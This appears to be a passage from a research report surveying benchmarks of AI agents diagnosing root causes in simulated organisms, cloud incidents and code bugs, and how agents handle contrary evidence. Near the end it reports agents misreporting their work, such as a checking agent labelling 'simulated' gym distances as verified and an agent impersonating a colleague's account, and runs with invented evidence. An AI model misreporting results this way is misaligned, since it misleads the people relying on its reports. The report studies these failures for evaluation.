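Here sⱼ is the activity of gene j, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly it activates or inhibits gene i. The term cᵢ is the effect of any active signals, and bᵢ is gene i's own tendency. The function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. The program repeats the calculation until the activities settle.

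In a companion paper, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) analyzed how seven language models handled organisms with one hidden fault. The fault was either a gene stuck high or low or a signal permanently on, and it pushed at least one phenotype out of its healthy range. Agents could block, boost or dampen genes and activate signals. They had 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few left over.

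Agents had to submit a final diagnosis before they could test a rescue, so they couldn't find a rescue by trial and error and then name whichever gene they had treated as the cause.

In one session on an easy organism, Claude Opus 4.6 made a working repair based on a wrong diagnosis. The agent blocked genes in groups of five, found two groups that shifted the abnormal phenotype, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments, it decided that gene G012 was stuck high and blocked it, and every phenotype returned to its healthy range. Unlike the refinery staff, the agent thought it was treating the cause, but the actual fault was that G018 was stuck low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it.

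### How large is the gap?

The table gives the results for the 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earned half credit if it named the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault. The rescue score is the share of abnormal phenotypes that returned to their healthy range.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
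| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

With only 20 organisms, the scores are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for Opus's diagnosis score runs from 31% to 79%. The intervals for diagnosis and rescue are clearly separate for Opus, Sonnet, Qwen and DeepSeek, but overlap for the three GPT models. GPT-4o rescued no more organisms than doing nothing would have. Doing nothing scores above zero because three organisms were so close to healthy that random noise could carry them into the healthy range.

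An earlier version of the scoring program gave two-thirds credit for doing nothing to an organism with one abnormal phenotype. A reviewer found the error, and the table uses the corrected scores.

The simple program's gap is 60 percentage points, larger than Opus's 45. Blocking any of several genes in LUCA may bring the phenotypes back, so finding a rescue evidently doesn't require much understanding, and part of the gap comes from the task.

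### Did the agents lack evidence?

Gogleva and colleagues first considered whether agents explored too little. Across all 60 organisms, including the easy and hard ones, Opus averaged 24 experiments and diagnosed 53% of faults, while GPT-4o averaged seven and diagnosed 7%. But within each model, sessions with more experiments did not produce better diagnoses. The difference between models may arise because stronger models both experiment more and reason better.

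Gogleva and colleagues also tested CausalSweep, a program that systematically blocks and boosts genes and is given the form of the equation but not the strengths of the links. On the medium organisms, it predicted 93% of phenotypes correctly in new experiments but scored only 10% on diagnosis. They conclude that thorough experimentation doesn't by itself reveal the cause. That conclusion holds less well for the hard organisms, where CausalSweep scored 55% and the best language model 40%.

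Agents could have identified 53 of the 60 faults, so unidentifiable faults don't explain most of the missed diagnoses. The researchers simulated every possible fault in each organism and looked for rivals that would produce nearly the same starting phenotypes as the true fault. The true fault had no such rival in 14 organisms. In 39 it had rivals that available experiments could rule out, and in seven it had one that they couldn't. Agents diagnosed about the same share of cases without a rival (31%) as cases with rivals they could rule out (30%).

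However, these simulations used each organism's true wiring, whereas the agents had to infer it from at most 31 experiments. The *LUCA* paper acknowledges that several networks can fit the same results. An agent may be unable to identify a fault that someone who knows the network could, so the figure of 53 is an upper limit.

The agents ran at least one discriminating experiment in 91% of the sessions where rivals could be ruled out, but only 30% of the sessions with such an experiment ended in a correct diagnosis. The 91% is little evidence of how well agents choose experiments. On average, about 12 of the 63 possible single interventions were discriminating, so an agent that picked ten at random would hit at least one about 90% of the time. One discriminating experiment may also not be enough, since in 15 of the 39 organisms no single experiment ruled out every rival.

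Faults in signals were especially hard to diagnose. Agents ran the deciding test in 36 of 56 sessions with such a fault, but only one earned any credit for its diagnosis.

### Testing a gene in both directions

Successful sessions differed most clearly from unsuccessful ones in how the agent had tested the true cause. The agent was right 71% of the time when it had pushed the faulty gene both up and down, compared with 4% when it had pushed the gene in only one direction.

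A gene stuck high is already at its maximum, so boosting it changes nothing, but blocking it can change a lot. A healthy gene usually lies between the extremes and can respond to both boosting and blocking. If an agent only blocks a gene and sees an overactive phenotype fall, the gene could be faulty, or blocking it could be compensating for a fault elsewhere. Boosting the gene as well helps distinguish these explanations.

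The contrast is only a correlation. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it again in the other direction, so the second test may be a result of good reasoning. Testing more genes both ways doesn't seem to be enough for accurate diagnosis. DeepSeek V3 did this for 43% of the targets it tested, the highest rate of any model, and diagnosed 22% of faults. Opus did it for 20% and diagnosed 53%. To find out whether the second test causes better diagnoses, researchers would have to supply it in randomly chosen sessions and withhold it in the others.

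The prompt may also have encouraged one-sided tests. It included a hint that blocking or dampening a gene stuck high should reduce overactive phenotypes. That is true, but blocking a healthy gene can also reduce them, as the G012 session shows. The researchers varied the gene names and the advice about using biological knowledge, but they ran those checks on healthy organisms and did not test the effect of this hint.

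### Where does the reasoning fail?

To locate the failure, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models parts of the diagnostic problem in separate prompts, starting with the prompt that gave the most help. It showed a model two candidate faults, the phenotype value each predicted for an experiment, and the observed value. When the result was decisive, the models chose correctly in 97% to 100% of cases.

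The models did much worse when the result was uninformative. The correct answer in these cases was "undetermined", but they gave it only 30% to 53% of the time and usually chose one of the candidates otherwise. This is premature closure on a small scale, because the evidence did not distinguish between the candidates.

The researchers then assigned each model one of the candidates as its working hypothesis. The models gave it up in 94% to 100% of cases where the result contradicted it. So holding on to contradicted hypotheses can't explain much of the gap, at least when someone has laid out the comparison. But DeepSeek V3 failed to keep its hypothesis in about a quarter of the cases where the evidence supported it.

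The last set of tests used complete experiment logs from 43 organisms, nearly all recorded in Opus sessions. All seven models read the same logs under three conditions. The last column of the table shows how often each model had diagnosed the same organisms in its own sessions.

| Model | Two candidates, with predictions | Two candidates, no predictions | No candidates | Own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
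| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The models could find the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments when given predictions for every experiment. Without the predictions, every model's accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to about 50%, the same as guessing. The same drop appeared with logs from Qwen's sessions. The models could compare an observation with two predictions but struggled to work out those predictions themselves.

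That step is hard. To predict what blocking G005 would do if G012 were stuck high, a model has to estimate from the log how the genes affect one another, then follow the effects through the network. The researchers also told the models they could "reason briefly" and limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Some models might do better with longer replies or a tool for running simulations.

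Qwen's results don't fit the explanation well. It named the fault in 77% of cases when given no candidates, but chose correctly in only 53% when given two. A model that can find the fault among all the possibilities should find it at least as often in a list of two, so the two-candidate question must have caused Qwen some other difficulty.

The last two columns also suggest that investigation mattered more than the elimination of explanations implies. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the organisms from its own sessions but 37% from Opus's logs, and Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 77%. These models may have had poorer evidence in their own sessions, or had trouble using the evidence they had while managing a budget and several other tasks.

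### Does it matter if the repair works?

Agents in other tests have also succeeded without a correct explanation. In *CausalGame* (2026), 30 AI agents designed experiments, submitted a solution that determined a survival rate, and explained it. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68% survival, compared with a possible maximum of 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning.

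*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 could observe the system but not intervene, it got 92% of task answers right but scored only 0.471 out of 1 for reconstructing the causal links. Different causal structures can produce the same observations, so some of the gap may reflect missing evidence. The paper also identifies stopping too early as a major weakness, and reports that having agents check whether their explanation was consistent with the data helped.

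Someone who only wants the organism to recover may not care which gene was at fault. Blocking G012 restored every phenotype, and finding G018 would have used up experiments without improving the result. Trying a rescue before the diagnosis is certain can be the right decision when the rescue takes few experiments, is reversible and is easy to check.

LUCA also can't show the harm that a wrong diagnosis might do later, because the organisms settle into a fixed state and nothing wears out. A compensating repair that works once doesn't fail afterwards. In the capability trap, the damage comes from what happens after the quick repair. *Shifting the burden archetype* describes a game in which people run a company in India's two-wheeler industry and the side effects of quick remedies accumulate. A version of LUCA in which compensating repairs later failed would show whether agents notice the failure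 and return to the diagnosis.

Gogleva and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows whether biologists with the same 31 experiments would show a smaller gap. The agents fixed the organism without knowing what was wrong. The factory studies can't replace the missing human comparison because the refinery staff had the opposite problem of knowing what was wrong but not fixing it.

The seven models are also well behind the best models of December 2026. Their diagnosis scores differed sevenfold, while their accuracy in predicting new experiments differed only 1.4-fold. Because diagnosis scores varied so much among these older models, the 55% for Opus 4.6 is a poor guide to how well the newest models would diagnose.

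## Do AI agents find the root cause when a computer system fails?

In tests published in October 2026, the best AI agents named the faulty component in about 87% of cloud service failures. Small and older open models did far worse in a study from January 2026. Even agents that name the right component often explain only part of how the fault spread.

### An incident in an online shop

A cloud system such as an online shop consists of many small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. It resembles a microworld because it has too many variables for anyone to watch, and a problem in one part affects the others. *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, from the University of Waterloo, explains that symptoms may appear several services away from their source. Engineers search for the source in logs (messages that programs write), metrics (measurements such as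 error rates) and traces (records of which service called which).

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows several agents through one incident in a demonstration shop. The cart service normally queries the inventory service to check whether a product is in stock. In this incident, the network entry for inventory stopped pointing to any running copy of the program, so cart's requests failed. Inventory had been handling about 1,450 requests a minute, but it handled 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault and none after that. It raised no errors because the failed requests never reached it. Cart's error rate rose nineteenfold, and the customer-facing frontend began to fail too.

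Restarting cart would be symptom-chasing. Two easy checks point to inventory as the source of the failure. Cart's log contains hundreds of lines about connections that inventory refused, and inventory's request count drops to zero.

Bi and colleagues ran every agent on the same model, GPT-6 Luna. An agent that wrote its own database queries found the cart service failing, searched the logs and saw refused connections. It then checked the inventory service's request count and named inventory as the root cause. Two hand-built agents, FoA and mABC, named cart instead. FoA matched the incident to a generic procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and accepted cart in the first round. mABC followed the chain of calls from the alarm but looked only at calls each service received, so it missed inventory, which had stopped receiving any. FoA's answer is premature closure, but its harness contributed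 by leaving out the log check.

### Small models and sixteen reasoning failures

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the models' reasoning from the effects of a complicated harness. They gave six open models a list of alarms already extracted from the data, and either a map of the system or tools for exploring it. The models had to name three candidate faults in order of likelihood. The 48,000 simulated scenarios drew on 300 fault records from two test systems, MicroSS (24 components and five types of fault) and Online Boutique (60 components and 15 types of fault).

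The table shows how often the first candidate had both the right component and the right type of fault. The model either received everything at once in a single pass or investigated step by step with tools.

| Model | MicroSS, single pass | MicroSS, tools | Online Boutique, single pass | Online Boutique, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 31% | 29% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27% | 27% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
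| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 26% | – | 0.7% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Command R+ 104B | 21% | 19% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most models did much better than guessing but were still usually wrong. In a third setup, where the model made a plan first, Llama 3.2 named the right component on MicroSS in 2% of runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Execution errors probably account for most of that shortfall, since they ended 77% of its planned runs.

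Riddell and colleagues then listed 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these runs, and agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table gives the share of runs with each failure.

| Reasoning failure | Single pass | Tools | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Unsupported causal link | 84% | 73% | 60% |
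| Invented evidence | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Misread metric | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Repetition without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| **Anchoring on one hypothesis** | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Cause placed after its effect | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Excessive speculation | <1% | 22% | 21% |
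| Logical fallacy | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| **Blaming the component that shows the symptom** | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Self-contradiction | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Imagined tool results treated as real | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| **Failure to update a belief** | <1% | 5% | 13% |
| Arithmetic error | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The three failures in bold are closest to the mistakes this report covers. Anchoring is a form of premature closure, and failure to update is persistence against evidence. Both are rare in a single pass, partly because of how the researchers defined them. A model can't ignore later evidence if none arrives, and they told GPT-5 to look for anchoring only where the model had a chance to explore.

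Runs with either anchoring or failure to update were correct less than 55% as often as runs without that failure, a gap of at least 15 percentage points. A hard incident could produce both the failure and the wrong answer, so this doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. The scoring may also strengthen the link with anchoring. A run counted as correct if any of its three candidates was right, so a model that considered more alternatives had more chances to be correct.

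Blaming the component that shows the symptom was associated with slightly better results, and Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the same scoring. A model that named inventory first and cart third would count both as correct and as blaming the symptom, so the figures can't show how much harm this mistake does.

Premature closure may also be more common than the anchoring figures suggest, since "Evidence too weak for the claim" includes cases where the evidence doesn't separate one cause from another. But the models had to name three candidate causes even when they believed in only one, which raised the figure for that category.

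### Correct answers with missing links

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents used the monitoring data they were given. The researchers ran each of ten combinations of harness and model on 500 failures in a ticket-booking test system, 5,000 runs in total. Nine combinations used Qwen3.5-Plus and one used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers mapped how each fault had spread and compared this path with the agent's account.

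They scored the services in the path and the links between them separately:

score = 2 × number correct / (number reported + number in the true path)

In the shop incident, the fault spread from inventory to cart and from cart to the frontend. Suppose an agent reports that it spread from inventory to cart and from inventory directly to the frontend. The agent identified all three services correctly, so its service score is 1. It got only one of the two links right, so its link score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

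With a harness called ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen named the right service in 79.2% of cases and Sonnet in 90.0%. When they named the right service, they explained how the failure spread about equally well, with average link scores of 0.66 for Qwen and 0.67 for Sonnet. Some missing links may only be gaps in the final write-up, since agents reported the path from memory of the investigation and didn't have to back each link with a query. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also describes agents that named the right component and cause without collecting all the relevant evidence.

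Agents often didn't use helpful evidence. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service around step 37 but never inspected its metrics, then returned to the symptom and blamed the affected service. Sonnet acted at least partly on the previous result in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Stopping too soon can't explain most of the failures, because failed runs were longer on average. With ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen took 51 rounds when it was wrong and 43 when it was right.

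Lu and colleagues looked for recurring mistakes in the 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs. Sonnet trusted the loudest anomaly in 42% of its failures and Qwen in 33%, but Sonnet failed only half as often, so these failures made up 4% of all its runs, compared with 7% for Qwen. Sonnet kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence in 28% of its failures and Qwen in 35%. Another common mistake was to treat silence as a sign of health, which would lead an agent to rule out inventory as the cause of the shop incident.

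### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues used their list of agents' mistakes to build DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that can be added to an existing agent. One part shows the agent what data exist before its first query, so it doesn't overlook a whole category. Another gives it a checklist before it starts and makes it reconcile its draft answer with the evidence it has gathered.

In one incident, a slow disk on a storage server delayed the services that depended on it. The original agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy. With DiagGuard, the agent went on to examine the storage servers and found the slow disk.

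Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of harness, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a test set of only 57 incidents, where they amount to 2 and 20 incidents. mABC gained the most, having previously found the right service in only 3.5% of cases with the same model.

A test on 400 other incidents, repeated five times, gives a steadier estimate. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the model processed 80% more text. The extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because with the checklist and final check but no data overview, the model processed even more text and reached only 47.6%.

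DiagGuard improved how agents collected evidence more than how they interpreted it. On the 57-incident set, the share of runs in which agents gave up on a data source after an error or empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. The share in which they misinterpreted the data did not fall significantly.

### Simple harnesses and newer models

The shop incident is one of 90 from eight public datasets that Bi and colleagues used to compare methods of root cause analysis. They tested three simple harnesses. One puts selected evidence into a single prompt, another lets the model write database queries, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Averaged over three mid-priced models, these harnesses ranked the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases. Five published agents built specifically for root cause analysis scored 16% to 53%, methods without a language model 6% to 39%, and random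 guessing 5.5%.

Stronger models did better still. The table leaves out MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which didn't finish all the cases.

| Model | Single prompt | Database queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | – | 86.7% |

The researchers couldn't afford to test other leading models such as Claude Fable. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Riddell and colleagues, who used different incidents and also required agents to name the type of fault.

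GPT-6.1 Sol examined fewer components than Luna and looked at the faulty one only slightly more often, but it was right far more often. Much of its advantage therefore came from how it interpreted the evidence. Sol was also more consistent than Luna, which solved about a third of incidents in only one or two of three attempts, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol with Codex or database queries. Giving the same model more time to reason added only two to four points.

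Bi and colleagues suspect that the published agents did worse because their programs fix part of the investigation in advance. They measured the share of each agent's model calls that were fixed, but among the published agents this share didn't correlate with accuracy. They acknowledge that proving their explanation would require removing the fixed steps from one agent and testing it again. DiagGuard suggests that guidance can help when the agent can still choose its own queries, and Bi and colleagues likewise propose offering procedures as optional advice.

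### Finding the fault in the code

After the faulty service is named, an engineer still has to find the error in its code. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 large systems that run across many computers. The agent receives the incident report and the code from before the fix, and must identify the lines that caused the failure. It doesn't write a patch, because a patch may suppress the symptom and leave the cause in place. LUCA separated diagnosis from rescue for a similar reason.

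One bug comes from ZooKeeper, which keeps a group of servers in agreement. Server C records a change, but servers A and B restart before they receive it. When C restarts, it replays the change and now holds data that A and B lack. The bug report mostly describes how servers elect a leader, so agents tend to search that part of the code. The main error is in the shutdown code, which keeps an old copy of the database in memory. A safeguard in the later synchronization step could reduce the inconsistency without fixing the shutdown code.

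GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, compared with 42.1% for the older o4-mini. Fewer than half of the blocks that Astra and Opus named were among the labelled causes. When the report had no usable record of where the program crashed, the best score was about 95% if the report named a faulty function and 66% if it named none of the faulty code.

Jiang and colleagues describe "tunnel vision", in which agents settle on a plausible piece of code and rarely look elsewhere. Only 21% of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two code files the agent had opened. That figure overstates the problem, because 80 of the runs were successful and most of those had started in the right place. Of the 44 unsuccessful runs, 27 ended with a diagnosis that included one of the first two files. This is better evidence of premature closure, but most of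 the 124 runs used GPT-5.2-Codex or o4-mini, so the pattern may not hold for the newest models.

### What carries over to a firm or an ecosystem?

Causes can be harder to notice than their symptoms outside computing too. One team in the Moro microworld, for example, overlooked the pasture. An agent that assumes a cloud service is healthy because it reports no errors could make the same mistake with a pasture or a supplier. Scoring the whole causal path would also be useful in a microworld, since it can reveal when an agent guessed the right cause by luck.

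Comparing the system with its earlier state is less reliable over long periods. In the shop, inventory worked at 01:59:22 and cart's connections failed a second later, so it is easy to compare the system before and after the failure. Over a year, other changes can hide an effect, as they did in the Moro team's fly count.

The cloud tests also depend on something being broken. Bi and colleagues excluded incidents with several separate faults and those where the system was behaving abnormally beforehand. Nothing was broken in the frame-making firm, so in a test based on it, the agent would have to identify the feedback loop that produces the swings in hiring rather than a faulty component.

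Finally, the agents in these tests mostly read records of past failures. Reading a log doesn't change the system, whereas a manager's experiment can cost money or damage the pasture. The agents also didn't see whether the problem returned after a repair. The tests can therefore show whether an agent blames a symptom, but not whether it would keep treating that symptom for months.

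## Do AI agents change course when evidence turns against them?

Some current AI agents change course when evidence turns against them, but others don't. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), agents looked up a fact after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5. Studies of older models found that agents often never mentioned contrary evidence that was in front of them.

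### Missed, explained away or accepted

Suppose an agent runs a shop and cuts prices to win back customers, but sales keep falling. The agent might go on cutting for any of these reasons:

| Reason | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|
| It misses the evidence | It never opens the sales report, or opens it and never mentions the fall |
| It explains the evidence away | It blames the weather without checking whether other shops lost sales too |
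| It accepts the evidence but keeps the policy | It writes that the cuts aren't working, then cuts again |

The decisions are the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Putting the sales figures in the prompt would help an agent that never opened the report, but not one that has read the figures and keeps cutting. Blaming the weather may be correct, so it is a mistake only if the agent could have checked.

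### Escalation of commitment in people

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on it in 1976, and Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) describe the procedure in the *Economics and Business Review*. Participants imagined that they were a company's finance chief and gave $10 million to one of two product lines. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two. Other participants read that somebody else had made the first choice. When the chosen line had done badly, people who had chosen it themselves gave it far more than people who hadn't.

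A related mistake is to let sunk costs, which can't be recovered, influence a decision. Suppose a firm has spent $10 million on a machine that will take another $5 million to finish. If the finished machine will earn $6 million, the firm should finish it, even though the whole project loses $9 million. If it will earn only $4 million, the firm should stop. The $10 million makes no difference to either decision.

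Later experiments cast doubt on Staw's result. Białek and colleagues gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's participants justified their first choice, and that step may have strengthened their commitment. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran only the condition in which people's own choice had failed, and also found no escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results.

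The kind of task also matters. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people honored sunk costs in imagined scenarios but did the reverse in a behavioral task. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people also persisted more when a partner had put in the effort, so persistence does not require personal responsibility. Because of this variation, there is no settled human rate to compare AI agents with.

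### What agents did with evidence in eight sciences

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as simulating molecules, while others required working out an unknown, such as which metal ions a solution contains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

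The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of the trajectories, apparently 626 of them. The model first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment, then linked related items, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted, or an old hypothesis and the one that replaced it.

Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver and adds chloride to test this, and a white solid forms. The agent then heats the mixture and the solid dissolves, which silver chloride wouldn't do. If the agent changes its hypothesis to lead, the labels record a belief revised after refutation. If it never refers to the heating result, they record unused evidence.

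Overall, agents left evidence unused in 68% of the runs, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after refutation in 26%. The table shows these shares for each model.

| What the run contained | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revised hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
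| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one result unused, whether or not that result was contrary evidence. Agents left evidence unused most often in the procedural tasks (82%) and least often in the tasks with something hidden (60%). Longer investigations give agents more chances to leave a result unused, which may be why Claude, the strongest of the three models and the one that used tools most, had a higher rate than GPT-OSS.

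The 71% includes agents that had no reason to revise because their first hypothesis was right. Unresolved contradictions, the closest measure of how often agents persist against evidence, appeared in 8% to 24% of runs.

The labels are also uncertain. Three experts reviewed 25 of the labelled runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But they were judging labels that Claude had already assigned, so their agreement doesn't measure how often Claude missed a link. A result counts as unused when a link is missing, so missed links would raise the rate of unused evidence. The researchers had told Claude to omit a link if it was unsure. Claude also read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later.

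The labels also depend only on what the agent wrote, so they can miss results it used without saying so. The rates of revision after refutation are uncertain too, because the appendix gives two sets of figures. Its table has 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, while its opening text has 4% and 1%.

### Is the model or the harness responsible?

Ríos-García and colleagues credit the model with most of the differences in performance and behavior. To separate it from the harness, they first gave each model a set of test questions from every domain and estimated its ability with this formula:

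chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of being right.

They then used these abilities to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

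This is good evidence that switching between the two harnesses made little difference to success, but weaker evidence about how agents treat contrary results. The researchers labelled runs from only one harness, ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, so the labels can't show whether another harness would have led agents to revise more. Both harnesses were also simple loops that differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. DiagGuard, which made agents reconcile a draft answer with the evidence, shows that larger changes to a harness can help.

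The researchers also replayed part of an earlier run at the start of a new one, as if the agent had taken those steps itself. In two domains with something hidden, replaying late steps from a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors the agent. But the replayed steps also used up the limited sample in the chemistry tasks, which may explain some of the drop.

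### Unused evidence in long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in only seven.

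In the 19 runs, agents sometimes explained evidence away and sometimes accepted it but changed nothing. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the trouble, so the loop came back in a different form.

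Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent's false belief persisted. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

All 95 runs failed, so they can't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and go on to succeed. A Claude model annotated the runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and in 59% of those the model placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake. The researchers did not report checking the model's labels of unused evidence against human labels. The runs came from collections published in 2025, so they used older models.

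*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in coding agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often got stuck in loops because they kept to a flawed plan. When the researchers added a second agent to review the first one's work, the pair solved 24 of 108 problems that the original agent had failed to solve. Some of that gain may have come from trying again.

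### Not found, not opened or overridden

Xiao and Yu used matched runs to find where contrary evidence gets lost. They wrote small collections of short documents about fictional people and events so agents couldn't answer from memory. In one experiment, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. Agents could make up to eight tool calls to search the collection and open documents. In half of the matched runs, the user added that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

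The table shows, in percentage points, what changed when the user made the suggestion. The last column shows how often the agent apparently still chose the wrong answer in runs where the user made the suggestion and the agent opened contrary evidence.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in runs that found contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
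| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected | 0–1% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. When a name was suggested, Luna put it in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when it wasn't. The search tool matched words, so it returned documents about that name. A different tool might reduce the problem. Qwen usually found the contrary documents but often didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened them but concluded against them. These runs don't show whether the agents explained the evidence away or never weighed it.

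The loss of accuracy may reflect trust in the user more than attachment to a belief. When agents had to state their own guess before searching, no model lost a detectable amount of accuracy.

The Claude Sonnet and Opus models did well here, but misleading early evidence could still affect them. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first page of search results. Putting a document with the wrong answer first made Opus 5 adopt that answer 26 percentage points more often. Opus never adopted it after opening the document with the right answer, but it often didn't open that document.

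### Do agents count sunk costs?

To test for sunk costs, Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten searches that pursued a dead end, then let them continue. Other agents received an equally long history of unrelated searches, so if the first group is less likely to switch to a productive line of search, the length of the history can't be the reason.

Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead end than after unrelated searches. Opus 5's switch rate fell from 100% of runs to 85%, and Qwen3-Next's fell from 87% to 23.5%. MiniMax's rate did not drop.

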